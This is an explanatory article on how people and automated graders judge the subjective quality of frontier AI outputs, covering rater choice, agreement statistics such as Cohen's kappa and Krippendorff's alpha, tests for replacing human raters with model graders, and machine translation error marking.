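# Human evaluation of subjective quality in frontier AI outputs, and the role of expert judgement

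## What it means to judge the quality of a model's answer

In AI research, human evaluation means having people judge a model's output. Researchers and companies use it for qualities such as tact, clarity and the promise of a research idea, which a program cannot settle because it has no stored correct answer to compare with the model's. The practice is older than chatbots, but it now matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

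Suppose a shop asks two models for an email telling a customer that an order will arrive two weeks late. Both emails give the correct order number and new delivery date, mention that the customer may cancel, and stay under the shop's 100-word limit. The first opens with two sentences about conditions in the shipping trade and doesn't give the new date until its last line. The second gives the date at once, apologises, and explains how to cancel. Nearly anyone who runs a shop would send the second email, but a program that checked every stated requirement would score the two as equal, because the shop never asked for the date to come first.

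### Checkable and judged qualities

The order number and the word count are checkable qualities, meaning that everyone who follows the right procedure correctly gets the same result. The answer to a sum is also checkable, as is whether a piece of code passes its tests. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is scored entirely this way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short program that returns an answer, and earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Tone, structure, persuasiveness and importance are judged qualities. Somebody has to read the output and form a view, and two competent readers may differ without either being wrong.

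Most real outputs mix the two. Code, for example, can pass every test and still be something nobody wants to maintain. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes a coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that measures whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* discloses that the company instructed the model, for its own FrontierCode runs, to avoid unrelated cleanup, excessive test files and unnecessary complexity, all faults that a program can have and still run correctly.

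Even in mathematics, a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning was sound. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, models had solved only three problems across all attempts when FrontierMath's hardest tier appeared, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last problem in the tier to be solved, and said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. An answer key gives a lucky assumption, a shortcut and a sound argument the same credit if they reach the same number, so it took a mathematician to notice the difference.

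Software can check every step of a formal proof, but deciding which theorems are worth proving still takes judgement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which a model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify mathematics. One person, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from about 650 still unsolved, picking those that seemed both significant and difficult. Epoch AI calls this approach "highly subjective". A verified proof can also be hard to read. The same announcement describes another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up from first principles a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The Lean version gives more certainty,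 but a mathematician who wants to understand the idea will read the 18 pages.

Answer keys also come from people, who make mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch had used two AI models to flag suspect problems and then had mathematicians review them one by one, henry reports. Even "checkable" answers therefore depend on someone competent to write the key.

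### Who rates, and what they see

A rater is a person who judges model outputs. Some raters are users of a product who vote on or score the answers to their own requests. They know better than anyone what they wanted, but they often asked because they did not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot a wrong one. Crowd raters need no training in the field they judge. A company can recruit them online in large numbers, and they usually judge answers to requests that someone else wrote. Expert raters have training or experience in the field. They notice things that others miss, but they are scarce and expensive.

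In the late-order example, a user would be the shop owner, a crowd rater would be a stranger imagining the customer's reaction, and an expert might be someone who has run a complaints department for ten years. Which raters are suitable depends on the quality the evaluator wants to measure. The expert might see that one sentence about cancelling promises more than the shop's terms allow. But ordinary customers are the authority on whether the email feels cold, and an expert may mark it down for breaches of house style that no customer would notice.

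A quality rating also depends on what the raters can see. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical item from machine translation, in which raters see an English sentence ("Great backpack but overkill on the straps"), a reference translation into German, and the machine's German version, which they score from 0 to 100. Without the English and the reference, a rater can judge only whether the German reads well. Evaluators also decide whether raters see the whole conversation or just the last reply, whether they may look things up, and how much time they get. A rater with two minutes for a ten-page report will mostly rate its layout and first page.

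A judgement is blind when the rater does not know who or what produced the output. Without blinding, a rater who expects the newest model to be best, or who dislikes machine-written prose on principle, may score an output by its source instead of its text. Evaluators therefore remove names and, when they show two outputs together, shuffle which one comes first. These steps rarely hide the source completely, because someone who uses a particular chatbot every day may well recognise its headings and favourite phrases. In studies that compare people with models, visible differences in length or formatting may also reveal the source.

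### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

An absolute rating is a score given to one output on its own, for example from 1 to 5. It lets an evaluator score any number of outputs and judge whether each one is good enough to use. However, raters interpret the scale differently, so one may give a 4 to an output that another gives a 3. A rater who has given the first good email a 5 also cannot give a better one a higher score. Some studies instead ask raters to choose a category, such as acceptable or unacceptable, which is simpler but records less detail.

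In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two outputs is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Most people would find this easier for the two emails than deciding whether the better one deserves a 4 or a 5. A comparison can also capture a difference too small to change a score on a five-point scale. But the result is only relative, so a model can have a win rate of 70%, meaning it wins 70% of its comparisons, even when the outputs on both sides are poor. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, and ten outputs already make 45.

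A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. A rubric for the email might add two points for stating the new date in the first sentence and subtract one for blaming the courier. The rater makes several narrow judgements instead of one broad one, and the evaluator can see which criteria gained or lost points. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so an email can satisfy every criterion and still sound impersonal and bureaucratic.

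These formats can produce different winners from the same work. AA-Briefcase, a test of office-type knowledge work, scores models both by head-to-head ranking and by how often they meet written requirements. Franzen reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the company's Claude Fable 5.2 in the head-to-head ranking, 1,800 to 1,785, even though Fable 5.2 meets the requirements more often. The head-to-head gap is too narrow to support strong conclusions, but two buyers who each read a different score correctly would still choose different models.

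### Reliability and validity

Ratings are measurements, and they can lack reliability, validity or both. Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, whether the same rater repeats it later or a different rater does. Studies of AI outputs most often report agreement between different raters, which statisticians can measure in several ways. Validity is how far a rating captures the quality it is meant to measure.

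Suppose ten people who read no German rate the English translation of a German medicine leaflet. The translation is smooth and friendly, but it mistakenly instructs patients to take the tablets after meals instead of before. All ten raters give it 5 out of 5, and would do so again in a month. Their ratings agree perfectly but are useless as a measure of its accuracy. Adding a hundred more raters who read no German would not help, but adding one person who reads both languages would.

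The classical theory of tests puts this in a short equation. An observed score X is the sum of a "true" score T and an error E:

X = T + E

If the errors are random and unrelated to T, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from T:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

When an evaluator averages the scores of n raters whose errors are independent, the error variance shrinks to Var(E)/n. If T and E have equal variance, one rater gives a reliability of 0.5 and the average of four raters gives 0.8. This is the usual argument for having several people rate each output, and it is sound when errors are independent. But "true score" is a misleading name for T, which is whatever would recur if the measurement were repeated, including any mistake that all the raters share. The error shared by the ten leaflet readers is therefore part of T, and averaging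 their scores doesn't remove it.

In the equation, Var(T) is the spread in quality among the outputs being compared, so a single rater's reliability falls when frontier models produce outputs that are closer in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. If that spread falls to a quarter of what it was, reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Low agreement about two strong models is therefore weak evidence of careless rating. It may not even be evidence of error, since one customer wants an apology and another wants only the date. In the classical equation, E includes such legitimate differences in preference as well as mistakes caused by tiredness or inattention.

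Reliability limits validity, since scores assigned by coin toss cannot track tone or anything else. But reliability is far easier to measure than validity, because an evaluator only has to collect the same judgement twice. A study that reports high agreement has therefore often shown less about validity than it seems to.

### Automated graders

An automated grader is an AI model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. It receives the instructions, the output and perhaps a rubric, and returns a score. Such graders are already in routine use because they are cheaper and faster than people. OpenAI, for example, used its GPT-5.4 to grade the answers of rival Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark. It is hard to know whether the grades are any good, because subjective quality has no answer key as arithmetic does. Evaluators therefore check the grades against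 the only standard they have, people's judgements of the same outputs.

Bavaresco and colleagues ran this check on a large scale. They asked 11 models to reproduce human judgements in 20 existing datasets, with more than 70,000 items in all, and where possible gave them the human raters' instructions. On graded scales, GPT-4o did best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Its correlation varied widely between datasets. It was 0.82 for steps of reasoning in school mathematics and 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations.

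Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best graders of 2026, but two patterns in the results are more interesting. The first is that every model matched non-expert raters more closely than expert ones on graded scales. Bavaresco and colleagues openly speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features, which models pick up easily, while experts apply the stricter criteria of their field. The comparison also spans different datasets, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the raters. The second pattern is that the models agreed with human raters more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a drawback because evaluators mostly want to grade machine-written text.

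Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that a grader and its human raters may agree because they share the same biases. A grader that exactly reproduced the scores of the ten leaflet readers would pass the leaflet. They advise validating a grader against human judgements for the particular task before using it, and add that the human raters may need validating as well. The evidence for an automated grader can be no stronger than the judgements used to test it, so using one still requires deciding who the raters should be.

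### When answer keys fill up

For years, most comparisons between models could avoid these problems by using questions with known answers. That has become harder because the tests "saturate", which means the best models answer nearly everything correctly and their scores are too close to tell them apart.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows how quickly this can happen. Most of its authors are professors and postdoctoral researchers, each of whom spent weeks turning a piece of their own research into a single problem. henry writes that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because a revision had cut the tier from 50 problems to 43 and corrected a dozen of them, but the increase would still be very large after any plausible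 adjustment for this.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a wider range, with 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Its creators meant it to be the final closed-ended academic test of its kind. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test that had once been difficult, but every model did poorly on the new one. By the time GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI listed a score of 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. That is a steep rise, even though the early scores were low partly because the organisers rejected any question that leading models of the day could already answer, and the later score benefited from tools.

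Harder tests with answer keys will continue to appear. One example is the Erdős problems, most of which GPT-6 Astra still can't solve. But such tests work only where software can verify the result. Phan and colleagues admitted only questions with an unambiguous and easily verified solution, and they say a high score on their test would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. It would not show whether a model can write a tactful email or pick a research project worth a year's work.

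Companies now make such claims when they sell their models. Testers found that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than its predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI quotes Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey, who says GPT-6 Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". These are testimonials, and Franzen points out that Anthropic selected the ones in its announcement. They may be fair descriptions by knowledgeable people, but a reader cannot tell from them how many testers disagreed, or what any tester would have said if the model's name had been hidden.

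## How agreement between raters is measured

When two raters have judged the same outputs, the simplest way to compare them is to count how often they gave the same judgement. Suppose raters A and B each sort 100 model answers into good and bad:

| | B: good | B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: bad | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 answers, so their percent agreement is 70%. This figure is easy to understand but hard to evaluate, because raters can also agree by chance. Two raters who tossed coins instead of reading the answers would agree about half the time.

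### Cohen's kappa

Chance-corrected agreement is what remains after subtracting the matches that raters would reach by guessing with the same habits. For two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Rater A calls 60% of the answers good and rater B calls 50% good. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "good" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the answers and "bad" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so p_e = 0.50. With an observed agreement of 0.70, kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often.

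The chance term in an agreement coefficient is a baseline for comparison. It doesn't describe how real raters behave, since even a rater who is unsure about an answer has read it. Different coefficients use different baselines, and the choice can change the resulting score considerably.

### When nearly every answer is good

Suppose the same two raters now judge a stronger model. Of 100 answers, both call 85 good and one bad, and each rater calls seven bad that the other calls good. They agree on 86 answers, far more than before. But each rater calls 92% of the answers good, so p_e = 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is only about 0.05.

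Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. A scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when all the agreement falls in one category. The problem is likely when frontier models are evaluated on ordinary requests, because most of the answers will be acceptable.

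The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement about which answers are bad. At least one rater called 15 answers bad, but both raters called only one of those bad. The ratings are therefore of little use to an evaluator who wants a list of answers to fix, though the 86% agreement is somewhat reassuring to one who wants to know whether a typical answer is acceptable. Computing agreement separately for each category helps show this difference. Agreement is 2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 14), or 92%, for "good" and 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 14), or 12.5%, for "bad".

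Some statisticians prefer a coefficient called Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, that term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters call good. AC1 is 0.84 for the stronger model and 0.41 for the first table, where it is almost the same as kappa. AC1 is less sensitive to prevalence, but a reader who saw only the 0.84 could not tell that the raters barely agree on which answers are bad. Studies with two categories should also report the full table, which has only four numbers.

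### Ordered scores, more raters and missing ratings

Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements equally, however far apart the grades are. Suppose two raters grade 100 answers, each rating 30 poor, 40 fair and 30 good, and they agree on 60. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30² + 0.40² + 0.30² = 0.34, so kappa is 0.39. It would be the same whether the raters were one grade apart on each of the other 40 answers or one chose poor and the other good.

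Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. It is 1 minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With quadratic weights, a one-step disagreement counts as 1 and a two-step disagreement as 4. Chance would produce one-step disagreements on 48% of the answers and two-step ones on 18%, so the expected weighted disagreement is 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20. If all 40 disagreements are one step, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40/1.20 = 0.67. If they are all two steps, it is 1 − 1.60/1.20 = −0.33. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes "adjacent" errors, which are typically minor disputes about a boundary, from "distant" ones. Researchers choose the weights, and linear weights of 1 and 2 would change the 0.67 to 0.52, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study reports its weights.

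Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that match on each output, averaged over the outputs. For example, suppose ten answers each have three ratings. All three raters agree on six answers and split two to one on the other four, where one pair in three matches. Observed agreement is (6 + 4/3) / 10 = 0.73. If 18 of the 30 ratings are "good", chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. Every output needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different outputs. Prevalence distorts this coefficient too, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking each category's contribution separately.

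In practice raters drop out, skip items or see only part of the collection. Krippendorff's alpha works with such gaps:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Suppose three raters score four answers from 1 to 5, and each answer happens to get two scores:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Answer 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | – | 2 |
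| Answer 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

If the steps of the scale are equal, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Within the four answers, the squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Across all 28 pairs of the eight scores, regardless of answer, the average is 4. So alpha is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875, which means the raters differ much less about the same answer than they would if the scores were shuffled among the answers.

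Alpha can use other definitions of distance. The ordinal version assumes that 4 is better than 3, but not that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses ordinal alpha because its raters scored responses on a five-point scale and not everyone rated every pair.

Agreement between numerical scores can also be measured with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variance in the scores that comes from the outputs themselves (the reliability ratio in classical test theory). Its different forms can give very different values. If one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the "consistency" form is 1.00, because it ignores the constant one-point difference, and the "absolute agreement" form is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*,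 recommend computing the single-rater versions of these two forms and of the classical "one-way" form. Near-equal values suggest that no rater is systematically high or low, while a consistency value above the absolute agreement value is a sign of bias. A constant difference may be harmless when ranking models, and evaluators can adjust for harsh and lenient raters, but it matters if a company plans to publish only answers that score at least 4.

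| Measure | Kind of rating | Who rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | The same two raters throughout |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two raters throughout |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | An equal number of raters per output, not always the same people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers | Two or more raters, with gaps |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more raters; the one-way form allows different raters for each output |

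### Averaging several raters

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of n raters from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of the mean = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4 and five raters, this gives 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. Ten raters would reach 0.87, and it would take 14 to reach 0.90, so the first few extra raters bring most of the gain.

Averaging many raters can raise reliability substantially. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports listeners' judgements of recordings of acted emotions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average. By the formula, an increase of that size requires averaging roughly 30 people. Both numbers are correct, but only the first applies when a company asks a single person. A reader who finds a reliability of 0.99 in a study of something as subjective as emotion should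 check whether it refers to one rater or an average.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and that the extra raters resemble the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of rating children's aggressiveness. A researcher can train more students as raters, but can't add more if the raters have to be a child's parents. Expert evaluation can face the same limit. If only six people in the world understand a research topic, it is pointless to calculate what twelve would achieve, and adding six graduate students would change what the panel measures.

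### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe these coefficients in words. The most popular labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called kappas of 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They based the boundaries on personal opinion. Fleiss proposed others, with 0.40–0.75 as "fair to good". Users of Krippendorff's alpha commonly want at least 0.80, accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and discard anything lower. The first table above has a kappa and an alpha of about 0.40, which is "fair" under Landis and Koch's labels, "fair to good" under Fleiss's, and too low to use under the convention for alpha.

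The labels also vary between measures and between papers. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which the study describes as "moderate" and "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale is inappropriate for AC1 because the two coefficients are not comparable. The Bangla speech study cites Koo and Li's guideline for calling intraclass correlations from 0.75 to 1 "excellent", while *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* cites the same guideline for applying that label only to values above 0.9.

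No single kappa threshold suits every task, because equally skilled raters can get different kappas on different tasks. If two raters each pick the right category 85% of the time, with all categories equally common and their errors spread evenly, their kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two researchers scored whether pairs of database entries refer to the same thing, and reached an "almost perfect" kappa of 0.902. Their kappa was 0.731 for true matches alone and 0.891 for non-matches, so pooling these two very different groups made both look easier to score than they were.

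A threshold is more useful when it is set for the decision the ratings will inform. A kappa of 0.4 from one rater may be enough to compare two models over thousands of answers, where random errors largely cancel, but it is not enough to reject a single answer on that rater's judgement alone.

### Disagreement as error or as information

All of these coefficients fall when raters disagree, whatever the reason. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels assigned for invalid reasons such as misreading the instructions, from human label variation, in which people assign different labels for valid reasons. Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The paper divides methods into those that resolve variation, by taking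 a majority vote or dropping disputed items, and those that keep it. The latter include what *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) calls perspectivist approaches, which treat disagreement as a source of information.

There are strong practical reasons to resolve disagreement between raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that most uses of ratings require one target per item, so only the signal that raters share is useful. Much disagreement is also unstable. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored a set of texts, including many on which they had first differed widely. The correlation between their scores rose from weak to 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. Some of that rise was bound to happen because the researchers had picked texts with unusually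 large gaps, but opinions that disappear on a second reading are unlikely to reflect deeply held standards. Some disagreements also come from mistakes rather than minority views, such as when a rater overlooks a wrong dose in a medical answer. If evaluators treated every label as a valid perspective, they could never use ratings to show that raters were badly trained.

The best argument for preserving disagreement is that an average can fail to describe any rater's view. Suppose ten people compare a short answer with a long one, and five strongly prefer each. The win rate is 50%, which looks like indifference even though all ten have a strong preference. Such a split is realistic, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disputes about model answers to length, format, personal taste and refusals. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites findings that raters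 disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference collections, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. It also argues that preserving such variation is an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values.

Raters can each score consistently and still disagree with one another. In the study of LLM homogeneity, raters saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order, and their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on the five-point scale. But the correlation between different raters was 0.445 for meaning and 0.688 for form, a gap that inattention does not convincingly explain.

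The Estonian and homogeneity results support opposite conclusions because they come from different tasks, and neither settles the question for a third task. An evaluator therefore has to look at raters' reasons for their labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues developed a two-round method for this and tried it on 500 items from a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Raters first explained each label, then judged whether each pairing of label and explanation was valid. Each of the 1,933 explanations received four such judgements. An evaluator can then remove a label that has no defensible explanation, but should keep two different labels for the same item if both have good explanations. The method is slow, and GPT-4, the best automated system they tested, was worse than people at finding the errors.

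Both Plank and Xu et al. ask researchers to publish each rater's scores as well as the average, which is a less expensive safeguard. Xu et al. also mention courts, which issue one binding ruling but still record the dissent. An evaluation can similarly report one headline score and note, for example, that a third of the raters preferred the other answer because it was shorter.

### Deciding whether an automated grader can stand in for a rater

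An automated grader's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A correlation of 0.5 would be poor if two people reach 0.9, but excellent if they also reach only 0.5. Some evaluations, such as OpenAI's GDPval, define their own agreement index, but it still needs to be compared with the agreement between people.

Comparing automated graders with human raters is misleading when their agreement is measured against different targets. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated graders with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the task's verifiable requirements, the average correlation was 0.418 between a grader and a single person, and 0.474 between two people. Against the mean of all three people, the graders' figure rose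 to 0.519, which made them appear better than humans. The graders had not improved; their figure rose because the mean of three people is a less noisy target than one person. The entity-alignment study has a similar mismatch, since its kappas of 0.743 to 0.871 for graders are against the two researchers' consensus, while the 0.902 is between the two individuals.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving one rater's scores out of the reference. They compare both this rater and the grader with the mean of the other two raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had already built a formal test on the same principle. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

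1. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each item, the evaluator measures how closely the grader's label matches the labels of the remaining raters, and does the same for the rater set aside. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label.
2. The evaluator counts the share of items on which the grader matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
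3. A paired t-test checks whether the grader's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the grader. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd raters.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and applies a correction for running several tests.
5. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters in this sense.

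Suppose the grader does better than one rater on 15 items out of 100, worse on 20, and ties on 65. The grader does at least as well as the rater on a 0.80 share of the items, and the rater does at least as well as the grader on 0.85. With an ε of 0.2, the allowance for experts, the 0.05 shortfall is about 2.5 standard errors below ε, and the grader wins the comparison. With an ε of 0.1, the allowance for crowd raters, it is less than one standard error below, and the grader loses. The same ratings would therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd rater.

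Calderon and colleagues intend ε as a trade-off between cost and benefit, and experts cost more, so that result is odd only if the test is read as a measure of quality. They allow other values if researchers justify them. In their data, nearly every model passed nearly everywhere once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Whether a grader passes thus depends partly on the ε chosen, and a low value seems easier to defend for high-stakes work.

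With the suggested values, the results depended heavily on the task. None of the six models, which are now several generations old, passed on expert comparisons of chatbot conversations when given no examples. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed for colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The prevalence problem also affected the new measure. On a test of summaries, a small model called Mistral did best on this measure even though its scores had the weakest correlation with human scores, 0.12. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly fives.

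The test requires the same people to rate many items, which is rare in crowdsourced projects. Omar and colleagues developed a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06. Of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 35% passed, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. No model passed on judgements of persuasiveness, where replacing one of the three human ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro's cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

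Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a grader that answers at random can pass if people barely agree. In simulations, random graders began to pass when the human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, which rules out most of their own datasets of preferences between generated outputs. Their simulations also show that a grader can pass by following the majority group of raters while misrepresenting a smaller one.

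### When graders agree with each other

It is tempting to run several automated graders and trust them when they agree. The work of Mukherjee and colleagues is a warning against this. On the same everyday questions, they found the following average correlations:

| Quality judged | Two graders | Two people | Grader and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting verifiable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
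| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

For language and hallucinations, the model graders agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% of the human level for language and 66% for hallucinations. For the verifiable requirements it was 88%. An evaluator who measured only the agreement among graders could not have told that their standards differed from people's. The evidence is limited because only one of the three qualities was verifiable, the five graders included some old models, and the gap varied greatly between languages, almost disappearing in Telugu.

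Other work finds similar dependence between graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a separately built type of grader and finds that the graders agree with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include shared training and a tendency to avoid giving top marks, but the data are not enough to tell these apart. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five graders reduce random error only about as much as 1.04 independent graders would.

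Mixing different models helps more, though less than adding people. On the language scores, Mukherjee and colleagues' results imply that one model grader correlates at about 0.25 with the mean of two people, and the average of five at about 0.38. They estimate that even an unlimited number of such graders would level off at about 0.40, below the 0.43 that one held-out person reaches. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five people would reach about 0.62.

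## Machine translation: crowd scores, professional error marking and rater calibration

Researchers in machine translation found early that crowd raters and experts can rank good systems differently. The field's main contest, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has compared systems every year since 2006. WMT relies on people to judge the translations because a text has many good ones.

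### Scores from 0 to 100

In the first WMT evaluation, participants scored each translation for meaning and fluency on five-point scales. Rankings replaced those scores in 2008, and a single score from 0 to 100 replaced the rankings in 2017, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues recount in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). For translations into English, crowd raters compared each output with a human translation of the same text, so they did not need to know the original language. For translations out of English, a mix of researchers and translators worked from the original. After the organisers discarded ratings from people they did not trust, the 2020 data had an average of only 0.86 ratings per passage for Chinese-to-English and 0.47 for English-to-German.

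Crowd scores are useful when many translations are garbled, because anyone can see that. In 2018 Microsoft researchers used them for a much finer judgement. Bilingual crowd raters gave the company's Chinese-to-English system and a professional translator similar scores, and the researchers announced that the system had reached human parity on news. Läubli and colleagues objected in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) that the studies supporting crowd ratings had used older systems and might not apply to better ones.

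### Professionals mark the errors

Freitag and colleagues tested this by having people judge WMT's 2020 entries again. They used 1,418 English-to-German passages and 2,000 Chinese-to-English ones, each with ten translations. Human translators wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones. Raters judged blind and saw each passage within its document.

For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors, with three marking each passage. Six other professionals scored the same passages from 0 to 6, also with three per passage. Crowd raters used the same scale, with one rating per passage. Comparing the professionals' scores with the crowd's is the cleanest test of expertise, because both groups used the same scale.

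The error marking followed a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each error, up to five per passage, and assigns it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. The rater also decides how serious it is. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. Each error then adds points, so a lower score is better:

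| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Whole passage too garbled to mark | 25 |

Suppose a Chinese newspaper reports that a city council rejected a plan for a new bridge on Tuesday, and a system translates this as "The city council has approved on Tuesday a plan for a new bridge", without a full stop. The first rater marks "approved" as a major mistranslation (5), the tense and word order as a minor grammar error (1), and the missing full stop as minor punctuation (0.1), for a total of 6.1. The second rater marks only the mistranslation and gives 5. The third marks the mistranslation and the grammar error, and gives 6. The passage's score is the mean, (6.1 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.7.

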